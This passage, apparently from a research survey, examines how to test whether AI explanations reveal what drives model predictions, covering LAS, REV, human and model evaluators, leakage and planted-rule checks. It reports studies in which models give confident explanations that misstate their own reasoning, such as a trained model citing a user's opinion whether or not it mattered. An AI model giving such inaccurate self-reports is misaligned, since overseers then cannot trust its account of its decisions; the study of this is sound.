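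LAS = ½ × [average gain over leaking cases + average gain over non-leaking cases]

The gain in a single case is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise the evaluator's accuracy on their cases by 40 percentage points, while the other ten lower it on theirs by 10. The plain gain is 35 points, but LAS is 15.

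The adjustment made a large difference. For one system that Hase and colleagues tested on sentence pairs, the evaluator predicted 94% of the answers correctly with the explanations, but LAS was about −16 points, mostly because the non-leaking explanations misled the evaluator. Human explanations scored about 4 points on the same task and 15 on the commonsense questions. When the three researchers did the evaluator's job on 600 cases, their leakage judgments correlated with the model's at 0.53, but the gains for individual cases correlated at only 0.29. They also caught leaks the model had missed.

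Hase and colleagues separately had crowd workers rate the explanations. The ratings were only weakly related to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

The test for leakage is crude. With two possible answers, an evaluator who learns nothing from an explanation still guesses right about half the time, so about half of the uninformative explanations get classified as leaking. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

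Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, measure what an explanation adds beyond restating the answer. They first write a "vacuous rationale", which turns the question and the answer into a statement. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it might be "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then compare two trained evaluators:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

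Here y is the answer, r the explanation and b the vacuous rationale. The evaluator g receives r and b, g′ receives only b, and each assigns a probability to y. If g′ assigns y a probability of 0.6 and g assigns it 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A score of 0 means the explanation adds nothing to the vacuous rationale, and a negative score means the explanation does not support the answer.

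Chen and colleagues found that vacuous rationales scored high on LAS and low on REV for one set of commonsense questions. They also had people judge how much new information four kinds of explanation supplied for 230 questions. REV ranked the four kinds in the same order as the people did, while LAS reversed two of them.

However, REV gives the evaluator the answer inside the restatement, so it measures how much an explanation supports a known answer rather than how well it helps someone predict an unknown one. Chen and colleagues also trained their evaluators on correct answers and human explanations, whereas Hase and colleagues trained theirs on the system's own answers. LAS is therefore the closer fit for a re-derivation test.

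Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *RORA* that leakage can still distort both measures. They scored four kinds of explanation for a set of yes/no questions. The useful kind was a list of relevant facts written by people, for example that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses.

| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
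| Relevant facts plus the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question restated with the answer | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

REV was highest for the bare answer, and LAS was higher for the restatement than for the facts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that REV has nothing left to measure when the restatement already determines the answer. Their own method trains a small model to find words that reveal the answer, then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. It trains the evaluator to do equally well on every version, so that the evaluator learns to ignore those words. In their own tests of the method, the facts score about the same with and without the answer attached, as they should.

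Another solution is to exclude free text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still measures the gain over a baseline without explanations, but shows the evaluator only which parts of the input mattered. This can't be done for a stated theory, which is free text by definition.

A theory that the tester fixes in advance can leak less, because the same sentence accompanies every query and so cannot contain a separate answer for each one. It can still reveal which answer is more common. If the system predicts that eight of the ten seeds will sprout, "most seeds sprout" is enough to match eight of its predictions. The tester can remove this advantage by choosing queries so that the system gives each answer equally often.

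### People predicting a classifier in 2020

Hase and Bansal ran what they describe as the first tests with people to isolate the effect of explanations. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted whether a neural network would classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and others whether a network would classify a person in census data as earning more than $50,000 a year.

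For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the output for the same new cases again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw a case with the model's prediction and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

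The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed influential words or features and their weights. Anchor gave a condition under which the model would very probably repeat its prediction. The prototype method showed the most similar case from the model's training data. The decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that reversed the prediction. The composite method combined the other four. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in participants' accuracy after they saw the explanations. The first two columns and the last two split the same responses in different ways.

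| Explanation | Film reviews | Census data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes, LIME on census data and the prototype method in counterfactual simulation, were statistically significant at the 5% level. If no explanation had any effect, we would expect about one of the 20 to be significant by chance. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, even with roughly 180 to 320 responses behind each figure, which suggests how little we can learn from ten seeds. Hase and Bansal urge caution because of the wide margins.

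Every participant received an explanation in the second round. No group simply studied the examples twice, so part of any improvement in the forward test could have come from the second look. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and the explanations were not written in ordinary prose, but later work followed the study's design. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. The researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions by the participants, which matters to anyone who hopes to judge explanations by reading them.

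### People predicting GPT-4 in 2026

Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using explanations a language model wrote for its own answers. GPT-4 answered yes/no questions that required background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and either reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. The researchers then changed each question in seven ways and had 28 student volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to the changed versions.

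In the first phase, the volunteers saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the changed question. In the second, they also saw the explanation. They had to choose yes or no each time and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The instructions stressed that they should predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their figures are better evidence that explanations make people more confident in their predictions. An inspector who reads a system's theory might become overconfident in the same way.

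Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers changed the questions. When they added background facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When they reversed an assumption behind the question, it rose only from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. On questions that GPT-3.5 rewrote, it fell from 56% to 54%.

The volunteers' written comments suggest that an explanation helped most when it stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question. When the change affected something the explanation did not mention, they had to guess. Occasionally a convincing detail misled them. One volunteer saw that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

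Hong and Roth had two language models do the same task, and both seemed to benefit far more from the explanations than the volunteers did. With explanations written after the answer, overall accuracy rose by an average of 32 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 16 for GPT-4.1, a stronger model. But the models, unlike the volunteers, could decline to guess, which counted as an error.

Much of the models' gain came from declining less often. On one set of questions, explanations raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy from 47.6% to 80.7%. The share of questions it answered rose from 56.6% to 91.4%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84.3% to 88.2%. Counting each declined question as a coin toss would put its overall accuracy at about 69% without explanations and 85% with them, which cuts the gain from 33 points to 16. That is still much larger than the volunteers' gain, but the two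 figures are not strictly comparable because the volunteers answered a smaller selection of questions.

A model judge and the volunteers made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions that both answered, while random guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Good results with a model judge therefore don't show that a person could predict the system's behavior from the same explanation.

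### Matching without use, and use without matching

An evaluator can reproduce a system's predictions from a theory that the system never used. If the seed system predicts by counting and writes its rule afterwards, a student who applies the rule may still show a large gain. The gain shows that the rule contains information about the system's predictions, but not that the system used the rule to make them.

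Results from Hase and colleagues illustrate this. In one of their systems, the model chose its answer from the question alone and then wrote an explanation, so the explanation could not have driven the answer. In another, a model wrote an explanation first, and a second model read it along with the question before choosing. On sentence pairs, LAS was 4.3 points for explanations written afterwards and 0.6 for those written first. On commonsense questions, it was −1.3 for those written afterwards and 3.8 for those written first. The margins of error overlap in both comparisons, so the score did not reliably identify the design in which the explanation could have affected the answer.

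Mayne and colleagues judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it makes the model's answers to similar questions easier to predict, and they describe a normalized gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness. The principle is reasonable, but "perfect" goes too far, because an explanation may predict well without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Hong and Roth are more careful, noting that an explanation can improve prediction even if the model made it up after answering.

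A low gain is also ambiguous, because the student may already know what the theory states. If he already believes that watered seeds sprout in the dark, the rule cannot improve his predictions, even if the system relies on it completely. A surprising theory gives a more sensitive test. If the system had stated that seeds sprout only when nobody waters them, the student could hardly match its predictions without reading the theory.

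He might also ignore the theory and answer from his own knowledge. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models often do this when they act as evaluators. Or he might try to apply the theory and fail, as GPT-4 did with the translation rules it wrote for Qiu and colleagues. A program could apply those rules, but a tester who had used GPT-4 as her evaluator would have concluded that they were worthless.

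A terse theory causes a similar problem. "Seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light" does not clearly imply whether a seed watered every other day will sprout. The system may have applied the rule along with an unstated belief that slightly less water does no harm, and the student cannot know this. One of Hase and Bansal's participants would have faced the same problem with an Anchor explanation that a review was positive because it contained the word "bittersweet". The altered review had "teary" instead of "bittersweet", so the explanation no longer applied.

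*Do Models Explain Themselves?* sets aside such queries, where the explanation implies no answer, as unsimulatable. This is fair to a brief theory, but it lets a theory that covers only two of the ten seeds get a perfect score. Hase and Bansal therefore required a prediction for every case. The tester can do both by having the student answer all ten queries and mark those for which he thinks the theory implies an answer. If he marks only two but matches the system on both, the theory is accurate where it applies but omits most of what determines the system's predictions.

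## Language models as evaluators: results and shortcuts

In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* used counterfactual simulation to test the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Language models wrote changed versions of the questions and also served as evaluators, predicting from an explanation how the original model would answer them. The explanations did not consistently fit the models' later answers. The paper measured the evaluators' accuracy only when they had the explanation, so they might have made some of their correct predictions without it.

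Models replaced people as evaluators mainly because people are expensive and slow. Hong and Roth's volunteers made 700 predictions in each phase. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, three of the five evaluators each made about 122,000 predictions with an explanation and as many without one. A model also retains nothing from the first round when it starts the second, so practice cannot account for an improvement. And because a model can score an explanation in seconds, a developer can use it to reward explanations during training.

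With a language model as the evaluator, the score now measures how much an explanation helps that particular model, which was already trained on a great deal of text about medicine, law and seed germination. A tester could look for a student who knows nothing about seeds, but would struggle to find a capable language model that wasn't trained on text about them.

### Four results from 2026

Mayne and colleagues asked models for yes/no judgments about moral dilemmas and about records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would help an evaluator predict the models' other answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation for answers about a passage of text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026),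 in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested whether models could explain it.

| Study | Models explained | Tasks | What the evaluator sees without the explanation | Gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes/no judgments in seven collections | Original question and answer | 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points |
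| Hase and Potts | Mainly gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B | Questions with two options | Original question and answer | Training added about 35 points with planted cues and 2 on ordinary questions |
| Hong and Roth | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Questions about a passage | Passage, original question and answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points for step-by-step reasoning, 2.8 to 4.5 for explanations written afterwards |
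| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B | Unexpected behaviour in conversations | The whole conversation | None before training, mixed after it |

In every case, the evaluator also saw the changed question or the proposed change. The gains are not directly comparable, because Hase and Potts report how much training improved the score, while the others report how much reading the explanation improved it.

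Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped evaluators predict the answers of all 18 models. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, a normalized gain of 0.35. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models do not always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 0.36, but even an evaluator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of only 0.78.

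The normalized gain varied widely by subject. It was 0.43 on diabetes records but 0.06 on moral dilemmas, where explanations from several models made the evaluators less accurate. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Across all subjects, all five evaluators were wrong after seeing the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

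Hase and Potts obtained their large improvement with cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The evaluator had to predict what the model would answer without the cue. On a collection of sentence pairs, training increased the share of cue-changed answers that the evaluator recognized from 12% to 87%. The trained evaluator gave false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. The 35 points in the table refer to a score that combines the recognition and false-alarm rates.

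Training helped the evaluator much less on ordinary questions, for which a language model wrote related questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". On two of four collections, training raised the advantage of reading the reasoning over seeing only the answer from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. On the other two, the evaluator improved just as much without the reasoning, which means that the models' answers had become more predictable and the reasoning did not account for the improvement. The evaluator did not improve on a fifth collection, of exam questions in many subjects. The gains on cues were also limited, since training hardly helped with cues that argued against an answer, where the combined score went from 53% to 57%.

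Hong and Roth found that the kind of text mattered more than how well it read. Telling their evaluator, GPT-5-mini, which sentence of the passage had most influenced the model's answer improved its predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote the selected evidence as a more fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but this ranking may not hold elsewhere. For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for users helped more than the reasoning, which was over five times as long.

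### Explanations borrowed from other models

An explanation may improve predictions of a model's answers by giving general information about the task rather than anything specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family, such as Claude 4.5 or Qwen 3, had written for the same answer. The replacements were nearly as useful for prediction, even though they could not have driven the first model's answers.

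For the GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 0.359 with their own explanations and 0.317 with borrowed ones. Across the five model families, borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own explanations. Hong and Roth found a somewhat larger difference. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

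Part of the gain in the first study comes from explanations reducing the evaluators' tendency to predict too many changes. When the model had kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. Mayne and colleagues count this reduction in the explanations' favour, but any text that made the original answer look well founded might have the same effect, whether or not it described how the model had reached the answer.

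The small advantage of a model's own explanations can't come from general information that other models also supply. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to self-knowledge that outside observers lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested for such self-knowledge by training two models on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour in new cases no better than the second did. The tests are different enough that both results could be right. Either way, the total gain greatly overstates how much an explanation reveals about the particular model that wrote it.

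### Why the results disagree

One of the behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues studied was a mistake the model Gemma 3 made when explaining a user's script. The script contained a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it.

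They turned thousands of such experiments into claims for an evaluator to judge, such as that renaming the inputs would change whether the model makes the mistake. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Five evaluators, from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims from the conversation alone and then with the model's own explanation of its behaviour, but the explanations did not help any of them.

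The researchers suggest that their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A question about a patient lists a few features, and a model that weighs them can name the ones that mattered. In the programming case, the model had apparently not noticed the influence that caused its mistake. If it had been able to report that the word "max" was misleading it, it probably would not have made the mistake. Hase and Potts's results partly fit this account, since their training worked best when a single planted remark was the cause.

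The baselines also differed. Evaluators in the study by Mayne and colleagues initially saw only a yes or no answer, while those in the other study saw the model's entire response, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add. In a related experiment on Gemma 3, Opus 4.8 ranked a true claim above a false one about 81% of the time from the conversation alone, which left less for any further text to add.

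Evaluator strength is a third difference. Mayne and colleagues used mostly small or inexpensive models, and the more accurate of these gained less from the explanations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. The difference remains after normalizing, with gains of 0.34 and 0.23. Gemini 3 Flash judged fewer cases, but the gap is large enough that a tester could raise a system's score considerably by choosing a weaker evaluator.

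However, the evaluators' strength alone can't explain the disagreement, because untrained explanations did not help even the weak evaluators in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. The tasks and the baselines must account for at least part of it. The tasks seem to me the better explanation only where the model could not see the cause. In the other cases, the evidence doesn't favor either.

### When explanations help weak evaluators and hurt strong ones

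Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models to explain themselves, using tens of thousands of reports from their experiments. Each report listed the causes of a behaviour and the edits that had confirmed them. The trained explanations helped the weakest evaluators but made the strongest ones less accurate. The researchers think the models had learned to give confident, specific explanations that were often wrong.

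A separate test supports this. Users asked the smaller model for a moral judgment and added their own opinion, and the researchers then asked the model why it had answered that way. After training, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the answer, and in 82% of those where the opinion had made little or no difference. Its explanations sounded like introspection but gave almost no information about whether the opinion had changed the answer.

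An explanation of this kind can still raise a weak evaluator's score. Suppose following the explanation gives the right prediction 65% of the time. An evaluator that is right 55% of the time on its own would improve by following it, but one that is right 80% of the time would do worse. A gain with a weak evaluator therefore shows that the explanation is better than that evaluator's guesses, which may be a low standard.

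Both strong and weak evaluators can underrate a good explanation. Karvonen and colleagues note that their strongest evaluators already predicted well from the conversation, so an explanation would have to be very good to add anything. They also warn that weak evaluators may fail to use an explanation that is largely correct. Testers should therefore report results for each evaluator separately, because the average effect across five evaluators could be near zero even if the explanations helped two and harmed two.

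### Predicting without reading the explanation

Poché and colleagues examined whether evaluators use explanations at all. They studied small text classifiers, such as one that assigns an occupation to a short biography. The evaluator first read a description of the task. In some versions it also read 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, along with explanations of how the classifier worked. It then predicted the classifier's output for 20 new texts, which came without explanations.

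This set-up is closer to a test of a stated theory than the other four, because some of the explanations were general. They listed the concepts that the classifier associated with each class, and the evaluator had to apply them to new cases. But the concepts came from the researchers' analysis of the classifier, not from explanations the classifier produced.

Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers chose texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which meant an evaluator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5. Yet evaluators given only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior, scored above 0.7 on several collections.

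If the classifier labelled 50 of 100 texts correctly, a score of 0.7 means that the evaluator's label matched the classifier's on 70 texts. At most 50 of those matches can be on texts the classifier labelled correctly, so the evaluator must have given the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 20 of the other 50, or 40%. If it matched fewer than 50 of the correct labels, it must have shared even more of the errors.

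Poché and colleagues describe this as a shortcut in which the evaluator solves the classification task and ignores what the classifier would do. That description is reasonable, but an evaluator that solved the task perfectly would score only 0.5. The evaluators scored higher because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. For example, a biography that makes a surgeon sound like a physician may mislead both. Choosing cases that a system gets wrong is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because an evaluator may make the same errors without having learned anything about the system.

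Adding explanations changed the evaluators' predictions only slightly. Three of the four evaluators did slightly better with them, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did slightly worse. The content of an explanation also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another used academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the label. Both methods scored 0.712 on average.

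The researchers also told the evaluator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed, but this generally lowered the scores. Explanations helped most clearly on an emotion dataset with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the evaluator's own knowledge was less useful. Poché and colleagues caution that these results do not prove that evaluators ignored the explanations. Their evaluators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently.

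### Hiding the names of the classes

One way to block the shortcut is to replace "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon" with "Class 0", "Class 1" and "Class 2". The evaluator may still recognize a biography of a surgeon, but the label names no longer show which class is correct. Without examples or explanations, it can do no better than chance, so any improvement must come from them.

Poché and colleagues found that hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. They wrote an explanation that only named the class, so that "Class 2" came with the single concept "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier reached its decisions, but it beat every real explanation method in all versions of the test with hidden names. It revealed what the labels meant, so the evaluator could again classify the texts itself. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully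 solve the problem, because a concept like "operating theatre" would identify the surgeon class just as well.

This is an unusual kind of leakage, because the explanation reveals what the labels mean rather than the answer to a particular query. The same could happen in the seed example if the tester calls the two outcomes A and B. An evaluator that knows about seeds can do well with only the theory "A is what happens to healthy seeds", even though it contains nothing about water or light.

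The class-naming explanation is still useful as a baseline. If a real explanation doesn't beat it, the evaluator may have learned only what the labels mean from that explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline in any test with hidden names. They also recommend choosing many cases where the system errs, using several evaluators, repeating the test often enough to get stable results, and reporting effect sizes. They suggest using new or difficult tasks that an evaluator cannot solve from what it already knows.

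They advise favouring better models as evaluators, which makes sense if a weak model cannot apply an explanation. But better models also tend to have more knowledge of the subject, so they may match the system's predictions equally well with and without the explanation. The tester then cannot tell whether they have read it.

### Making the evaluator use the theory

One solution is to move the test to an invented domain by replacing "seed", "water" and "light" with made-up words, so that the rule becomes "torvas open when given mell daily, whatever the hask". An evaluator has no background knowledge about whether torvas need mell. If it matches five of ten predictions without the rule and nine with it, the difference must come from the text.

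Karvonen and colleagues describe a user who asked a model for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model portrayed him as the peace-seeker of the history books in 29 of 30 responses, but in only three of 30 when the researchers replaced his name with a fictional one. This was a story-writing task, but a model evaluating an explanation could disregard a stated theory about a familiar subject in the same way.

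The made-up words also remove background knowledge that the evaluator legitimately needs to apply a theory. To apply a rule about light to a seed in a closed cupboard, for example, the evaluator needs to know that cupboards are dark. The tester would have to add such facts, and each one could reveal something the made-up words were meant to hide. If the system being tested also sees the made-up words, it can't use its knowledge of real seeds, so it may rely on its rule more than usual. It is safer to record the system's predictions about real seeds and translate only what the evaluator sees.

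A tester can avoid made-up words by using theories that contradict common knowledge, such as the rule that seeds sprout only when nobody waters them. The tester could obtain such a theory by giving the system a table in which the dry seeds sprouted and the watered ones rotted. But a low score would be hard to interpret, because the evaluator might have failed to follow a rule that the system did follow. In the benchmark that He and Chen describe, language models did far worse at applying rules that contradict the real world. The test also provides little evidence about systems that work from ordinary data, because they will seldom state such theories.

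The tester could instead keep ordinary theories and choose queries on which the system errs. This takes many queries when the system is accurate. If it errs on 2% of seeds, she needs about 2,500 queries to find 50 errors, and she has to know what happened to each seed.

A more serious problem arises when the stated theory is true. The system then departs from its theory whenever it makes an error, perhaps because it misread the query. Suppose the system follows a true rule for 98% of seeds. An evaluator that applies the rule would match 98% of the system's predictions on ordinary queries, but only 50% on a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. An evaluator that knew the truth would also score 50%, so the rule would appear to add nothing.

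Errors that the theory itself implies are more useful. Suppose lettuce seeds need light to sprout, so the rule "seeds sprout when watered daily, whatever the light" is wrong about them. An evaluator that applies the rule predicts that a watered lettuce seed will sprout in the dark, while one that uses its own knowledge predicts that it won't. If the evaluator and the system both predict a sprout, that is good evidence that the evaluator used the rule and that the rule describes the system's behaviour. However, a good theory implies few errors, and the tester has to know which cases it gets wrong.

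Hase and Potts selected questions in a way that doesn't require knowing the truth. They kept only those on which the evaluator's own answer differed from the model's, so the evaluator had to rely on the reasoning to make sense of the model's behaviour. But every evaluator then needs a different set of questions, and none of the sets is typical of how the system is used. A tester who selects questions this way should also report the gain on an unselected set.

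She can also check whether the evaluator is using the theory by giving it a false one. If the evaluator makes the same ten predictions after reading "seeds sprout only in the light" as after reading the system's real rule, its agreement with the system is not evidence about either rule.

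## Checking the tests on systems whose mechanism is known

Different tests of the same explanation often disagree, according to a 2024 comparison by Parcalabescu and Frank cited in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Under one common test, reasoning counts as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that much of the reasoning that failed this test, and more than half of it in some models, counted as faithful under other tests. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard for settling such disagreements when nobody knows how the model actually reasoned.

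Researchers can measure how often a test is wrong only on systems for which they already know the right verdict. The result is a false alarm if a theory fails the test but does drive the system's predictions, and a miss if the theory passes but doesn't drive them.

### Planting a rule

Researchers can train a model to follow a rule of their choosing, as Sherburn and colleagues did with ArticulateRules. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also controlled how the models explained their answers. Each of their 720 small models read ten facts about a case, such as a car or a film, and answered yes or no. The right answer depended on a hidden decision tree, a series of questions about one to four of those facts. The researchers trained a third of the models to follow each answer with a true explanation, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70". They trained another third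 to cite facts that the tree did not use, and the rest to give no explanation.

Two stronger language models then tried to predict each small model's answers. GPT-5.1 read ten cases with the small model's answers, and in some runs its explanations, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 new cases. With true explanations, this worked at least as well as any method that also examined the small model's internals. When the explanations were missing or false, measuring how strongly each fact influenced the small model's output improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points.

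Every explanation in *Pando* came after the answer, so none could have driven it. The true ones are faithful without driving the answers, like the seed system's sentence about nine of the ten watered seeds. A re-derivation test should pass the true explanations and fail the false ones. If the goal is to find out whether the text drives the answer, passing the true ones would be an error.

A model may also learn something slightly different from the planted rule. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give each attribute of an option a certain weight when choosing. The weights revealed by the models' choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87. The models could then report their weights with some accuracy. Models without this training could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so the reports did not come from general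 knowledge. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) uses a similar design and compares a model's report with the weights it actually uses. This is fairer than comparing the report with the intended weights, because a model that learned the wrong weights may still report them accurately.

Planting a rule in the prompt is quicker. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes 86 such cases, built to check a method that explains a decision by masking words in a note. In some, the model must classify the note as "immediate" if it contains either of two code words. If both are present and the model obeys the rule, masking one changes nothing, so a tester who masks them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. In other cases the rule requires both words, so masking either one should change the answer. The seed system has a similar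 redundancy, since its records can replace a deleted rule.

### Building a system that has to use the text

A developer can instead build a system whose predictions have to pass through the text. For example, a model can translate a problem into symbols, which a program then solves. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that this avoids the problem of faithfulness for structured tasks but does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where such translation is not feasible.

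For rules in ordinary language, the two evaluators in *Pando* come close to a system whose mechanism is known. GPT-4.1 predicts from a rule that GPT-5.1 wrote, without seeing the ten cases the rule was based on. GPT-5.1 writes the rule before the new cases come up, so it can't hide their answers in the wording. Kumar and Talukdar worried about this kind of leak in systems that predict from an explanation alone. GPT-4.1 might fall back on its own ideas about cars or films. Still, if a tester replaced the rule with one about different facts and the predictions didn't change, she should suspect a problem with the test before suspecting one with the system.

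### Editing one fact

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) changed what a model believes to create explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. They told one copy of a model that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

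In the main experiments, the edit was a sentence in the prompt that the model had to treat as a new fact. The researchers also supplied the explanations, because a model's own explanation may not mention the edited fact. They then counted how often each test gave the faithful explanation the higher score:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

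A test that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. Four of the tests change the explanation in the ways that Lanham and colleagues introduced and score it by how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. For paraphrasing, a smaller fall is better. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed most to the answer with those that contributed most to the explanation. The simulatability test measures the gain for a small evaluator, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

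The table gives scores for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) before the slash and Gemma 2 (9 billion) after it.

| Test | Checking facts | Counting objects | Reasoning in several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Keep only the first third | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
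| Paraphrase | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

Replacing the explanation with dots was the only test that did significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The table omits a fourth task, on analogies between cities and countries, because its edits were unreliable. If an edit works, the model should assign the faithful explanation the higher probability, but this happened in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The researchers suspect that the edits conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities.

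The simulatability scores are near 0.5 because of the experiment's design. Both explanations imply that Rihanna is not a singer, so an evaluator predicts "no" from either one. Zaman and Srivastava gave no credit for ties in the first version of the paper, where Qwen scored 0.013 on checking facts, compared with 0.501 in the published version. If the underlying results were the same in both versions, about 98% of the pairs were ties. Asking whether Rihanna is a lawyer would have separated the explanations, since only one implies that she is. The experiment therefore shows that re-derivation needs queries on which rival theories disagree, but it gives little evidence of how well re-derivation works with such queries.

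The good result for dots also needs care. The score is the model's confidence in its answer with the explanation, minus its confidence with the dots. In one variant, the researchers replaced the whole explanation with a single set of three dots. The second term is then the same for both explanations, provided that both lead to the same answer, so it cancels:

score(faithful) − score(unfaithful) = confidence(faithful) − confidence(unfaithful)

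The variant favours whichever explanation makes the model more confident. A copy that has just read that Rihanna is a researcher will probably be more confident after an explanation consistent with that. The main version used dots for every character, so the terms cancel only roughly. In both versions, the researchers wrote the two explanations themselves, so neither explanation had produced the copy's answer. The test detected explanations that matched what the model had been told, which is closer to testing whether an explanation is faithful than whether it drives the model's predictions.

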